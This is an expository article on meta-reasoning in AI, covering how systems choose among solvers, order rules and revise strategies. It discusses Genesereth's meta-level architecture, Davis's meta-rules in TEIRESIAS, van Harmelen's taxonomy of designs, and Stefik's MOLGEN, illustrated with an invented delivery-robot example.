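# Meta-reasoning as control of problem solving: choosing solvers, planning strategies and revising them

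## Reasoning about reasoning: the two levels and their terms

Meta-reasoning, often written "metareasoning", is reasoning about a process of reasoning. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to the part of a system that controls which problem-solving method the system uses, how long it runs that method, and when it switches to another. Psychologists study a similar process in people, called metacognition. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) describe metacognition as knowledge, awareness, monitoring and control directed toward one's own mental activity. Such control matters most when a system has several methods for solving a problem and too little time to try them all.

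In this invented example, a delivery robot has 30 minutes to bring a parcel across town and can use one of two route planners. The rough planner produces a route within a second, but the route takes about a quarter longer to drive than the shortest one. The exact planner finds the shortest route but takes four minutes, during which the robot waits at the kerb. Which planner gets the parcel there sooner depends on the trip. If the shortest drive takes 20 minutes, delivery takes 25 minutes with the rough planner and 24 with the exact one, including planning. If the shortest drive takes 12 minutes, delivery takes 15 minutes with the rough planner and 16 with the exact one. The two are equal when the shortest drive takes 16 minutes. The robot cannot know the driving time before it plans, so it has to choose a planner using an estimate, perhaps from the straight-line distance.

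Suppose the trip is the 20-minute one and the robot waits for the exact route. Ten minutes into the drive, it learns that the road ahead is blocked. Sixteen minutes remain before the deadline, and the shortest detour takes 12. The exact planner would now use up the whole four-minute margin, while the rough planner would get the parcel there with a minute to spare. The robot should therefore switch to the rough planner, even though neither planner has changed since the start.

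Each planner is a *solver*, meaning any method the system can run on the problem itself. The planners' reasoning about streets and turnings makes up the *object level*. The town, where the robot perceives and drives, is the *ground level*. Weighing four minutes of planning against a shorter drive belongs to the *meta-level*. A *strategy* is a policy for choosing the next solver or inference step when several apply, such as "use the exact planner for drives over 16 minutes and the rough planner otherwise". The robot is a *resource-bounded agent*, meaning it has too little time, memory or computing power to work out the ideal action. By the definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, every person is one too. An agent with unlimited computing speed would get the exact route at once and would not need to choose between planners.

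*Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems* (Boddy and Dean, 1989) gives an earlier version of the example, in which a robot courier delivers parcels in Manhattan. The courier has to divide its planning time between the order of its stops and the paths between them. It is probably worth spending time to find a tour that avoids the Lincoln Tunnel at rush hour, but not to refine a path that runs straight down Fifth Avenue. Boddy and Dean ran simulations on a grid in which each point had a 20% chance of being occupied. A robot that worked its way around obstacles as it met them took about three times the unobstructed travel time, compared with 1.07 times for one with a complete planned path. Their scheduler used averages like these to decide how long to spend planning each path. It worked backwards from the last path because the courier could plan later paths while travelling earlier ones.

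### Two levels, or three

Genesereth (1983), in *An Overview of Meta-Level Architecture*, divided the actions of AI programs into two classes. Base-level actions combine to achieve the program's goals, and meta-level actions determine which base-level actions to perform. In a program that proves theorems, the inference steps are base-level, and deciding their order is meta-level. In a database system, reading and changing records is base-level, while query optimisation, the search for an efficient way to answer a request, is meta-level.

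Genesereth suggested picturing the levels as separate agents. The base-level agent perceives and changes some environment. The meta-level agent's environment also includes the base-level agent. The meta-level agent observes the base-level agent, works out what it should ideally do, and modifies it to do that. Genesereth compared this to the instruction-fetch unit of a computer, the circuitry that picks up the next instruction, except that in an AI program the fetching can be quite complex.

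Viewing the meta-level as an agent is useful because it shows that the meta-level has the same problems as any other agent. It needs information about the base level, and Genesereth listed several ways to provide it. The meta-level can maintain a model of the base level and update it after every action, inspect the base level when it needs a fact, or receive reports from base-level actions as they happen. The meta-level's own choices also take time, and they may need to be controlled in turn, which could lead to a regress of levels.

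Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, a short manifesto meant to give researchers a common framework, drew the arrangement as two loops. In the familiar loop, the object level receives perceptions from the ground level and selects actions there. The added loop has the same structure one level up. The meta-level receives information about the reasoning at the object level, which is *monitoring*, and sends back decisions about that reasoning, which is *control*. The meta-level thus observes and directs the robot's planning in roughly the way the planning observes and acts on the town.

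For Cox and Raja, the most basic meta-level decision is whether to act or keep reasoning. Their example is a planner that always has a current best plan and improves it with time. The decision depends on whether the expected gain from more planning outweighs the loss from delaying action. They note that an agent can make this simple decision without perceiving the ground level. That would be enough for the delivery robot at the kerb, but not after the road closes, because that event in the town changes both the value of the current plan and the time left to replace it.

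Monitoring, which Cox and Raja call the less well studied side, can be as simple as collecting running times to build a profile of each algorithm. It can also mean diagnosing a failure. Their example is Meta-AQUA, a program that tries to explain odd events in stories and keeps a trace of its own decisions. When an explanation fails, a learning component examines the trace for the cause and sets goals for what to learn. Meta-AQUA takes no actions at the ground level, so a system does not need to act in the world to have a meta-level.

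The two schemes use the term "meta-level" differently. In one example, the blocks world, a toy setting in which a robot arm stacks blocks, Genesereth counted the arm's movements as base-level and *all* planning as meta-level. Cox and Raja would put the movements on the ground level and the planning on the object level, and keep the meta-level for reasoning about the planning. By Genesereth's usage in that example, the delivery robot's route planners would be meta-level. The three-level scheme seems to fit a robot better because it separates choosing a street from choosing a planner.

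### Knowledge about patients and knowledge about rules

A meta-level mostly uses a different sort of knowledge from the solvers. In *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference*, van Harmelen (1989) distinguished *domain knowledge*, which describes the subject the system is expert in, from *control knowledge*, which concerns how to use the domain knowledge. Van Harmelen admitted that there was no formal definition of the difference, which can be subtle, as two rules from a medical system show. "Use inexpensive blood-tests before expensive blood-tests" is domain knowledge because it is about blood tests, whereas an instruction to apply rules that mention inexpensive tests before rules that mention expensive ones is control knowledge because it is about the rules themselves.

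In many consultations the control rule and the domain rule would lead to the same tests in the same order, but they are different rules. A system that follows the control rule will consider its rules about cheap tests first even if it ends up ordering no test, and a doctor with no computer could follow the domain rule. One attraction of distinguishing them this way is that it allows a purely syntactic check, which classifies an expression by what it mentions.

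Control knowledge can be general or specific to one domain. The rule about rules that mention blood tests is useless outside medicine, whereas "use cheap rules before expensive rules" would work in any field, and van Harmelen counted both as control knowledge. The distinction between domain and control knowledge is also separate from the one between declarative knowledge, which is written as statements of fact, and procedural knowledge, which is written as steps. Domain and control knowledge can each be written in either format. For the delivery robot, "the bridge is slow at rush hour" is domain knowledge, and "with less than 20 minutes left, use the rough planner" is control knowledge. The planner rule would transfer to another town much better than the remark about the bridge.

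### What a meta-level has to decide

Most work on meta-reasoning concerns one or more of the four decisions the delivery robot faced: which solver to use, in what order to use several, how long to run each, and when to change course. These decisions affect one another. For example, a robot that runs the rough planner first has a route to fall back on, so it can set off at once and let the exact planner work on the far end of the trip during the drive, much as Boddy and Dean's courier did. A long run of the exact planner then delays the robot less than it would if the exact planner ran first.

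The same decisions appear in current robotics. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) use a meta-level that repeatedly chooses between planning for one more short interval and carrying out the next action of the current plan. When it chooses to plan, it also chooses the planner's settings, and such a controller may also swap one algorithm for another. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a radioactive site. Every pause to plan adds to its exposure, so it is best to stop and plan where radiation is low and then move through the high-radiation areas without stopping.

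Where an agent plans can matter as much as how long it plans. Underwater vehicles often rely on a remote server for planning and reach it by satellite, so they can plan only at the surface. Sometimes acting first makes some planning unnecessary. Budd and colleagues describe a robot in a building with doors it cannot open. The robot may do better to check whether a door is open before planning routes through it, because those routes are useless if the door is closed.

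Architectures differ considerably in how they build the meta-level into the system and in whether it acts at every step or only when something goes wrong.

### Is it only good algorithm design?

Such broad definitions raise the question of what they exclude. Cox and Raja (2011), in their introduction to the book *Metareasoning*, conceded that the term is overloaded and that no single definition is generally accepted. Ernest Davis (2011), a computer scientist at New York University, criticized the term's broad use much more strongly in a review of the book. One contributor had described a robot that expects an office at the end of a corridor and finds a cupboard. She wrote that without metalevel reasoning, the robot would take the cupboard for a very small office. Davis replied that correcting the robot's expectation is ordinary belief update, for which AI already has Bayesian methods and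 several others.

Davis also raised the objection in reverse. Robert Kowalski had argued in 1979 that an algorithm consists of logic plus control, meaning a body of inference and a regime that guides it. On this view, a substantial part of computer science is about improving control, and Davis's examples included dynamic programming, compiler optimisation and database query optimisation. The most awkward case for Cox and Raja is selective deepening, which the chess machine Deep Thought used with great success. The program picks out particular positions in the tree of possible moves and searches more deeply beyond them than elsewhere. The chess moves are the ground level, the evaluation of the tree is the object level, and the decision where to deepen is the meta-level. Selective deepening therefore fits the scheme exactly, yet people do not generally call it metareasoning. Davis asked whether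 they should and, if not, what the difference is.

Davis was mostly right about usage. One exception is Genesereth, who had already listed query optimisation as meta-level in 1983. Another is Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), which used the word in its title to describe a selective game-playing search. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat alpha-beta search, the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions with the same evaluation function. However, a few researchers' usage does not settle where the boundary between the two levels lies.

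A program's behaviour does not show whether it has a meta-level. Genesereth pointed out that, given suitable base-level actions, a compiler could turn any procedure described at the meta-level into an ordinary base-level program. The compiled program would take the same steps with less overhead but have no meta-level. The difference between the two programs must therefore lie in how control is built into them.

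Van Harmelen's thesis, written two decades before the objection, offers the best starting point for an answer. It defines a meta-level architecture as one that represents its control knowledge explicitly, meaning that someone can inspect this knowledge and modify it to change what the system does. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its intended use. For example, an interpreter for the logic programming language Prolog may be written in C. The C code is a meta-level for the person who maintains the interpreter, who can read and change how it runs Prolog programs, but not for someone who writes Prolog programs and can't inspect or modify the C code.

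This helps, but alone it lets in too much, because nearly all source code is open to somebody. For an agent that has to control its own reasoning, a narrower condition seems right: the choice between computations must still be open while the system is running, and the system must make that choice using information about those computations. In today's generative AI, authors now apply "metacognitive" to anything from prompting techniques to tool use. Ji and colleagues set a similar condition for this field, arguing that monitoring counts as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control.

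This test sorts Davis's examples fairly well. Textbook dynamic programming, which solves a problem by solving its subproblems and storing the results, fails because the designer fixed the order of work in advance and left the program nothing to decide. A query optimiser that compares ways of answering the current request passes, and so does selective deepening. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) described such a technique in ChipTest, the 1987 North American computer chess champion, which used knowledge gained during the search to decide where to search deeper. This is a limited form of metareasoning, since the program follows a fixed rule that it cannot alter. The cupboard example fails, as Davis thought it should, because the robot only revises a belief about the building. It would pass if the robot concluded that its method of recognising rooms was unreliable and changed to another.

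On this reply, metareasoning differs from good algorithm design largely in that the system makes decisions as it works, rather than the designer making them beforehand. That difference is a matter of degree. The reply also doesn't address another of Davis's complaints, that several chapters of the book dealt with forms of scheduling without explaining which features of their problems made metareasoning the better tool. Scheduling already has an immense literature that doesn't use the word metareasoning.

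For the delivery robot, we can at least say what such features would be. If every drive took more than 16 minutes and no road ever closed, its designer could install the exact planner and leave out the meta-level. A meta-level is worth having only because trips differ and roads close, and only if it takes little effort. Budd and colleagues say that metareasoning must take less effort than it saves. On each of the robot's trips, the right choice of planner saved one minute, so a meta-level that took two minutes to choose would have made every delivery later.

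## Strategies written as explicit rules

The delivery robot had only two planners to choose between, but a program with a large store of rules may find that dozens of them apply at a single step, and testing any one of them can set off a long chain of further work. Randall Davis's *Meta-Rules* (1980) calls this condition *saturation*, meaning that the program retrieves too many applicable pieces of knowledge to realistically try them all. (Randall Davis is not the Ernest Davis who criticized the term "metareasoning.") He worked with MYCIN, a medical program that used rules to identify the organism behind an infection. His own program, TEIRESIAS, helped people build systems like MYCIN, and in it he developed *meta-rules*, which are rules about how to use other rules.

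Davis thought large systems could hardly avoid saturation, where too many rules apply at once. Most AI problems have no algorithm that fixes the next step, so the choice is at best an informed guess among several candidates. Powerful programs also seemed to need a great deal of knowledge, and the more rules a program has, the more of them will apply at once. Giving each rule such precise conditions that few ever match together is difficult because people build large knowledge bases one rule at a time. Whoever added the hundredth rule would have to compare it in detail with the other ninety-nine, and might have to revise the conditions again after the next addition. Davis therefore accepted that too many rules would match and looked for a way to guide the program's choice among them.

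### Where a strategy acts

Davis divided the use of knowledge into three steps. In *retrieval*, the program collects everything that bears on its current goal, such as all the rules that could identify an organism. In *refinement*, it prunes or reorders that collection. In *execution*, it applies what remains. Retrieval had traditionally received most of the attention, but strategies are applied during refinement. An ordinary subroutine call leaves nothing to refine because the programmer has already chosen the one procedure that will run.

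Other systems of the time could also order their options, but they tended to leave the reason for the order implicit. Suppose a programmer wants the processes in group A to run before those in group B, and gives group A a priority of 6 and group B a priority of 5. During a run, an unrelated event makes the A processes less urgent, and the program lowers their priority to 4. Group B now runs first, and nothing in the program records that group A was meant to run before it, or why.

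Some of MYCIN's rules used their conclusion as one of their conditions. For example, if the organism already seems to be pseudomonas and the patient has skin lesions, that is further evidence for pseudomonas. Such rules had to run after all the others, or the final result could depend on the order in which the program used them. *Strategies, meta-rules for guidance* (1979), a draft chapter on the same system, describes how this constraint was handled over time. At first, an obscure piece of recursive code enforced it. Later, a separate function reordered the rules. Then the developers sorted the rule lists by hand, which added no work at run time but left no trace of the constraint in the program. As a meta-rule, the constraint became a single statement that a user could read and a programmer could edit.

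### Rule 27 and the recession

Davis explained the mechanism with a program that recommends shares. One of its rules, Rule 27, applies when the investment is long-term, it should be low-risk, and the economy is heading for a recession. Pacific Gas and Electric is then a likely choice, with a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The program works backwards from its goal. To recommend a share, it retrieves every rule whose conclusion is about which share to buy and tests each rule's conditions. Any condition it cannot yet settle becomes a new goal. Testing Rule 27 may therefore mean working out whether a recession is coming, which can take a lot of computation. Since most conclusions are uncertain, the program normally tries every rule it retrieved and combines the evidence, stopping early only if one rule's conclusion is certain.

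Metarule 1 also has conditions and a conclusion, but its conclusion is about rules. If the index of leading economic indicators has climbed steadily for several months, then each rule whose conditions mention a coming recession is likely (0.7) not to be useful.

Before testing any of the share rules, the program looks for meta-rules that belong to the same goal and finds Metarule 1. It asks the user about the index, and the user answers that it has been rising. The program then searches the list for rules that mention a recession, finds Rule 27 among them, and in effect gives it a utility of −0.7. A final pass deletes any rule whose utility is −1, meaning definitely useless, and sorts the others with the most useful first. Rule 27 stays on the list but moves to the end. If time is limited, the program uses it on more promising rules, and if one of them settles the question, it never has to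 investigate the recession.

Meta-rules can also put one group of rules before another. For clients over 60, Metarule 2 puts rules that mention low risk before rules that mention high risk, with a strength of 0.8. Van Harmelen's control rule about blood tests has the same form. The program combines such orderings, so if A comes before B and B comes before C, it infers that A must come before C.

The two meta-rules can conflict. If the client is 65 and the index is rising, Metarule 1 puts Rule 27 at the end of the list. But Rule 27 mentions low risk, so Metarule 2 puts it ahead of Rule 76, which recommends a gambling company as a high-risk investment. Davis's sorting procedure places one rule before another if an ordering constraint requires it or if its utility is higher, and here the two tests give opposite results. He did not say which should take priority, though the word "requires" suggests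 the ordering constraint. The program does have a way to resolve conflicts between two orderings. If one meta-rule puts group X before group Y with strength 0.6 and another reverses them with strength 0.4, the program weighs the two with the method it already uses for conflicting medical evidence.

The same mechanism works at higher levels. Before the program uses its meta-rules, it checks for second-order meta-rules that would prune or reorder them, and it continues upwards until it reaches a level with no rules. In practice this prevents an endless regress, because people write rules for only so many levels. The program used only one level of meta-rules, and Davis found no second-order ones, although he had not looked very hard.

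### Why not just add a condition to Rule 27?

Metarule 1 is about whether Rule 27 is worth trying, not whether it is correct. Even when the index is rising, a power company may be a good purchase before a recession. But a recession is unlikely then, so testing for one will probably be wasted work.

If a programmer deleted Metarule 1 and instead gave Rule 27 a fourth condition, that the index has not been rising, Rule 27 would fail whenever the index had been rising. It would fail even if a recession was coming and the program could have found other signs of it. The program would then never reach the recommendation through this rule, whereas with Metarule 1 it would reach it late.

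In Davis's medical parallel, a ten-year-old with sudden sharp abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting might have acute intermittent porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children. A doctor would look into appendicitis and other possibilities first, because porphyria is so unlikely at that age and takes a lot of work to diagnose. But if a program's rule for porphyria required a minimum age, the program could never diagnose it in a child.

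This argument is convincing for meta-rules that delay other rules, but less so for those that delete them. Davis and Buchanan's *Meta-Level Knowledge* prints four of MYCIN's meta-rules. The first applies when a culture comes from a non-sterile source. It concludes with complete certainty that rules which identify the organism by comparing it with an earlier one will not be useful, so the program deletes them. Adding a condition to each of those rules would have had the same effect. Davis and Buchanan nevertheless used this meta-rule to illustrate the difference between usefulness and validity, while *Strategies, meta-rules for guidance* states that the line of reasoning "is not valid" for such cultures. The meta-rule is still more convenient, because it avoids repeating the same condition in many rules.

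### Picking out rules by their content

Metarule 1 covers any rule that mentions a recession in its conditions, without naming Rule 27. The program finds these rules by examining the code of each rule on its list. Davis called this way of referring to rules *content reference*. The program can do this because the rules follow a regular format. Each type of condition has a template that gives the order of its parts, such as object, attribute, value. The program uses the template to find the attribute and checks whether it is the one for a coming recession.

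Suppose an expert later adds a rule that recommends a discount grocer when a recession is coming. At the next consultation, Metarule 1 will also cover that rule, without being edited. If the expert removes the recession condition from Rule 27, Metarule 1 will stop delaying that rule. This is the simplest way a strategy can adapt to new knowledge. The strategy stays the same while the set of rules it controls changes.

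Davis compared content reference with two alternatives, in which a strategy either lists rules by name or refers to labels that a programmer has attached to each rule. The three approaches differ in how much upkeep they need.

| How the strategy refers to rules | After someone adds or edits a domain rule | After someone adds or edits a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| By name | Check every strategy to see whether it should name the rule | Check every rule to see whether the strategy should name it |
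| By external label | Update the rule's labels | Often nothing, but a new kind of label means going through every rule |
| By content | Nothing | Nothing |

The programming language PLANNER allowed advice to refer to procedures by name. In an example from *Strategies, meta-rules for guidance*, a poker program's advice for winning a hand is a list of three procedures: bluff, draw three cards, cheat. If someone writes a fourth procedure, the advice will not lead the program to it until a person edits the list. Advice by description would put psychological ploys first, then anything that improves the hand, and finally anything that guarantees a win. It could cover new procedures that fit these descriptions automatically. But descriptions are harder to write, because the programmer has to work out what the named procedures were for.

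Labels avoid some of this work, but a programmer can change a rule and forget to update its label, which is then false. Labels also make it awkward to add a new strategy, such as Davis's example of trying rules with three or fewer conditions first. With labels, every rule would need a new entry for its number of conditions, whereas with content reference the programmer writes one function that counts them.

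The program could also infer content that a rule did not state. Rule 42 recommends the restaurant company Wendy's for a short-term investment in a small food-service firm, and never mentions risk. To decide whether Metarule 2 covers it, the program applied the rules it normally used to judge investments. Food service depends on many minimum-wage employees, which makes it sensitive to inflation, and that is some evidence of high risk. It also depends on foodstuffs, whose prices fluctuate widely, which is stronger evidence. A stable dividend is evidence against high risk. On balance, the program treated Rule 42 as a rule about a high-risk investment.

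Davis acknowledged several limits of this approach. The function that looked for mentions could not tell "the risk level is high" from "the risk level is not high". Some useful facts are not in a rule's code, such as how recently it was changed, which matters if recently changed code is more likely to contain errors. Reading arbitrary code is difficult even for people, and TEIRESIAS could do it only because its rules were so uniform. Searching the rules also takes time. Davis proposed doing most of the search between consultations and storing the resulting lists, which would combine the flexibility of descriptions with the speed of names. But if a rule were added during a consultation, the program would have to recompute at least part of those lists.

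Meta-rules also gave only limited control. They could prune a list of rules or change its order, but they could not express a conditional plan or set a time limit for a rule to succeed. A rule's failure can be informative, but it did not trigger any meta-rules, so the program could not revise the rest of its list in response. The meta-rules also could not switch the program from one search method to another. Davis proposed rules for this, such as one that favours working backwards from the goal when many paths leave the starting point and very few reach the end, but he was still developing them in 1980.

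### Control written as axioms

Genesereth went further and let programmers state the search method itself in logic. His interpreter is a short loop called the scheduler. On each pass, the scheduler advances a clock and calls an inference procedure to find a task that can be proved to be *recommended*. It then carries out that task, records it as executed, and starts again. The program has no other way to choose an action, so all control knowledge has to contribute to a proof that some task is recommended.

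The proof starts from the tasks that are *applicable*. If the program wants to prove *q*, and its database contains "*p* implies *q*", then taking *p* as a new goal is applicable. If *q* is something a user could answer, then asking the user is applicable too. In the simplest system, one more axiom makes every applicable task a recommended one. To be more selective, the programmer replaces it with an axiom that uses a third term, *preferred*:

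> applicable(*k*) and there is no applicable *x* with preferred(*x*, *k*) → recommended(*k*)

The programmer can then write preferences one at a time. Genesereth's examples include trying all the rules before asking the user, and using more certain rules before less certain ones.

Two further axioms define the depth of a goal. The original goal has depth 0, and each subgoal is one level deeper than the goal it serves. With depth defined, a single preference determines the whole pattern of search:

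> depth(goal of *k*₁) > depth(goal of *k*₂) → preferred(*k*₁, *k*₂)

Suppose the share program's goal of choosing a share has depth 0, and it has two subgoals at depth 1: whether a recession is coming, and how much risk the client should take. It starts on the recession and produces a new subgoal at depth 2, whether factory orders are falling. Under the axiom above, the program prefers the deeper goal, so it turns to factory orders next. It follows each line of reasoning down before taking up another, which is depth-first search. Swapping the two terms in the axiom's conclusion to give preferred(*k*₂, *k*₁), with the scheduler and all the other axioms unchanged, makes the program prefer the shallower goal and turn to the client's risk. It then deals with every goal at one level before going deeper, which is breadth-first search.

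This style lets a programmer specify as much or as little control as they like. They can begin with a set of facts and a program that searches blindly, then add preferences until hardly any search remains. If they fix the order of every step, the result is a conventional program. Genesereth wrote such a program for stacking three blocks. It is much longer than the same routine in the programming language Lisp because the axioms have to state the order of steps, which Lisp leaves implicit.

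However, preferences that are sensible separately can block each other. If one applicable task uses a more certain rule and another serves a deeper goal, the certainty axiom prefers the first and the depth-first axiom prefers the second. Since each task has another preferred to it, neither is recommended, and the scheduler has nothing to do until the programmer adds an axiom to break the tie. Davis's program could at least weigh opposing advice by its numerical strengths, though he doubted that numbers could settle every conflict.

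Genesereth's group used this approach with MRS, which *The Architecture of a Multiple Representation System* (Genesereth, 1981) describes as a tool for programmers building models of the world. Programs built with it included a calculus program, a simulator for digital hardware, a small tax adviser and DART, which diagnosed faults in computer hardware. To build DART, the developers first wrote facts about digital electronics and the circuit being diagnosed, and applied a general inference procedure to them to generate tests. They then added control axioms to make the process more efficient. Because reasoning about control itself takes computation, they finally compiled many of the axioms into the inference procedure, partly by hand.

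### How much the early systems tested

Davis wrote only about a dozen complete meta-rules while developing TEIRESIAS, and MYCIN did not need them. In June 1978, no goal in MYCIN had more than about 50 relevant rules, and the program ran them all. Davis admitted that meta-rules had "somewhat the character of a solution looking for a problem". The share program did not provide a second test, because he had made it from MYCIN's design by replacing a few words, changing infections to investments and the bacterium *E. coli* to the telephone company AT&T.

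MYCIN tried every rule unless a completely certain one succeeded and ended the search early, so reordering the rules could change its final answer only in that case, and usually did not. But users now saw the program pursue the more sensible lines of reasoning first, and it could explain them. When the share program asked about the index of leading indicators, the user could type "WHY", and the program would reply that the answer would help it determine a strategy, then display Metarule 1.

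As evidence that careful selection can save a great deal of work, Davis cited a chess program by David Wilkins that used chess knowledge to plan its search. It found good moves as deep as 19 single moves ahead while examining only 109 positions. Wilkins estimated that the best conventional programs would have needed about 10¹⁴ positions to find the same move. However, this compares the program with an estimate, and Wilkins's program did not use Davis's meta-rules. Genesereth's examples covered a wider range of subjects than MYCIN and showed that people could build working programs this way. But he did not report running times with and without the control axioms, so the examples do not show how much time the axioms saved.

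The early evidence therefore supports explicit strategies more as a way to organize and explain a program than as a cure for saturation. Davis had been uneasy that his framework did not distinguish between advice that would suit any subject, such as trying completely certain rules first, and advice about one subject, such as trying rules about high-risk shares first. One of the next projects, Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN*, concentrated on explanation and reorganized MYCIN's knowledge for a program that taught diagnosis. They put a general diagnostic strategy into meta-rules, separate from the medical facts, because MYCIN's strategy was embedded in its medical rules, where the teaching program could not access it. Clancey (1983) argued in *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design* that this separation makes a system easier to understand and lets developers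 reuse the strategy in systems for related problems in other fields.

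## How the meta-level plans a strategy and when it takes over

TEIRESIAS searched for meta-rules every time it drew up a list of applicable rules, even when the choice was easy. Other designers used the meta-level only when something went wrong, or had it control problem solving throughout. Van Harmelen classified these designs by their *locus of action*, meaning the level at which the system is working at a given moment. They range from systems that work nearly always at the object level to systems that work nearly always at the meta-level.

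### Five ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, which van Harmelen called *object-level inference*, a single interpreter works on the problem and reads control advice at fixed points in its cycle. One example is a version of Prolog by Gallaire and Lasserre (1982). Suppose a Prolog program lists many fathers and their children, and defines a grandfather as the father of someone's father. Standard Prolog takes the conditions of a definition from left to right. If a user asks for Pete's grandchildren, it finds Pete's few children first and then their children. If the user asks for Pete's grandfather, it goes through every father on the list and checks whether one of his children is Pete's father, and almost all of these checks fail. In Gallaire and Lasserre's system, the programmer can add advice that a question about fathers should wait until the name of the father or the child is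 known. The interpreter then begins with Pete's father, and the same definition works well in both directions.

In this design, only advice passes down, and nothing passes up because there is no separate meta-level process to receive it. The advice can refer to the state of the computation, such as whether a variable has a value yet or how deep a goal is. But programmers can give advice only at the points the interpreter provides. Gallaire and Lasserre let them reorder clauses and conditions, but the search always worked backwards from the goal and returned to the most recent choice after a failure.

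A *reflect-and-act* system alternates between the levels. On every cycle, the object level passes up all the steps it could take, and the meta-level passes back the one to take next. TEIRESIAS worked in roughly this way. Van Harmelen objected that such a meta-level only chooses among options the object level has already produced, so the system still has to search the object level's large space of possibilities. The system also goes through this exchange when there is only one option.

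In *crisis management*, the object level runs alone until it cannot continue. Jansweijer, Elshout and Wielinga (1986) built a system of this kind, PDP-0, as a model of beginners solving problems in thermodynamics. It kept a tree of its goals, with a record of what it had tried on each. When no known strategy applied, or a strategy unexpectedly failed, a supervising component passed the difficulty up. The meta-level assigned it to one of a few types of impasse, chose a general repair for that type, and turned the repair into a new or altered goal tree, which it passed down. (The cognitive architecture Soar also works from impasses.)

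A crisis-management system can imitate reflect-and-act with less overhead by treating every choice between several rules as a crisis. However, a solver can do badly without ever getting stuck. A delivery robot whose meta-level acts only in a crisis would keep using the exact planner as the deadline approached, because the planner would still be producing routes. In VMT (Hudlicka and Lesser, 1984), the meta-level instead began a diagnosis when the object level's performance failed to meet an explicit standard.

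In *subtask management*, the meta-level passes down a task and gets back a solution or a failure. NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger's reorganised version of MYCIN, is an example. Each of its tasks is an ordered list of meta-rules with a focus, such as the bacterial culture under discussion, and sometimes a condition for stopping early. A setting determines whether the program goes through the list once or repeatedly, and whether a success ends the pass. The meta-rules can call another task, request data, or apply a medical rule through the inference system taken over from MYCIN. Once that system starts on a question, the meta-level's diagnostic strategy cannot interrupt it before it returns an answer, even if the chain of inference is long and unpromising. Van Harmelen called this the black-box effect.

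PRESS, an equation solver by Alan Bundy and colleagues, is an example of full *meta-level inference*. By one of its axioms, the program can solve an equation in which the unknown occurs exactly once by finding that occurrence and isolating it. In log₂(*x* + 3) = 5, for example, *x* occurs once, and undoing the logarithm gives *x* + 3 = 32, so *x* is 29. In ln(*x* + 1) + ln(*x* − 1) = ln 8, *x* occurs twice, so the axiom does not apply until another method has combined the two logarithms into ln(*x*² − 1).

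PRESS tries to prove a statement about the equation, such as that isolating *x* gives a certain answer. The algebra happens as a by-product of the proof, so the meta-level has no separate algebra solver to instruct or get results from. This makes the search much smaller, because there are many ways to rewrite an equation but few strategies that suit it, and a wrong strategy usually reaches a dead end quickly. The main drawback is that the meta-level has to simulate every object-level step, which takes time. PRESS also has no flexible way to choose among its strategies. It tries them in a fixed order, applies the first that fits, and starts again at the top.

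Van Harmelen preferred this last type because it is the only one in which a programmer can inspect and change all of the control knowledge. That is a good reason for a developer to prefer it, but not evidence that such systems solve problems faster. The boundaries between the types are also less firm than the scheme suggests. The thesis discusses the theorem prover NuPRL as a meta-level inference system, but its summary table lists NuPRL under subtask management.

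### MOLGEN: postponing a choice, then guessing

PRESS's fixed order of strategies and NEOMYCIN's task lists are plans that a person made in advance. A program can also treat choosing what to work on next as a planning problem. Stefik (1981), in *Planning and Meta-Planning*, took this approach with MOLGEN, which planned gene-cloning experiments.

Many programs of the time kept their waiting tasks on a single list, called an *agenda*, and gave each task a priority. Stefik argued that this becomes unmanageable when a program has many goals, because setting one task's priority may require considering all the others. The number of pairs that could interact grows with the square of the number of tasks, and the number of groups grows exponentially. He thought much of the confusion came from mixing object-level decisions with meta-level ones.

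MOLGEN therefore had three layers, which Stefik called spaces:

- *Laboratory space* described what a technician can do. It held 74 general kinds of object, such as enzymes and antibiotics, and 13 specific operations, such as cutting DNA with an enzyme.
- *Design space* held operators for building a plan out of laboratory steps, for example by comparing a predicted result with the goal or by replacing an abstract step with a specific one.
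- *Strategy space* held four operators, named Focus, Resume, Guess and Undo, which decided what design work to do next.

MOLGEN's design space corresponds to the object level and its strategy space to the meta-level. Laboratory space stood in for the ground level, since MOLGEN could simulate an experiment but not perform one. A simple loop above the three layers determined which strategy operator ran next. Stefik proposed that designers can keep adding layers until the top one contains only trivial knowledge. By van Harmelen's criteria, MOLGEN seems closest to subtask management, though its tasks could pause partway and resume later.

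MOLGEN planned mostly by adding *constraints*, limits on what an acceptable solution may contain. For instance, it could require a bacterium with a certain property without yet choosing the bacterium. Stefik's companion paper, *Planning with Constraints* (1981), explains that such a planner describes abstract states first and refines them later, so it can deal with the important considerations before the details.

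The Focus operator sent every design operator a message to search the plan for new work, put the tasks they found on an agenda, and ran them in order of priority. A design step that lacked information was suspended instead of forcing a choice. When Focus found no new work, Resume restarted any suspended steps that could now continue. Stefik called this alternation the *least-commitment cycle*.

In one experiment, the plan was to carry the gene for rat insulin on a piece of DNA called a vector. MOLGEN added the constraint that the enzyme matching the ends of the vector must not cut the insulin gene. It then had to carry this constraint back to earlier steps of the plan, but it suspended that job because the relevant cutting step did not exist yet. Other design steps later added the cutting step, and Resume restarted the job. MOLGEN therefore did not have to choose an enzyme early and then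 check whether the choice was a mistake.

When Focus and Resume both ran out of work before the plan was complete, the plan was *under-constrained*, meaning that what MOLGEN knew did not settle any of the remaining choices. The Guess operator then got a numerical rating from each suspended step for its best option, committed to the highest-rated one, and returned control to Focus after that single guess. For example, if the laboratory had no object in stock that met the constraints, MOLGEN suspended the step looking for one. If nothing else turned up, it could guess that it should plan to build the object.

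A guess could lead to an *over-constrained* plan, in which the requirements could not all hold. The Undo operator then looked for a guessed step whose output the failed step had used, and removed that guess's effects from the plan. If it found no such step, it printed an apology and stopped. Undo could not trace all the consequences of the guess it removed, and it did not check whether removing the guess had solved the problem. Stefik called it the least developed of the four operators, because he had put most of his effort into avoiding the need for it.

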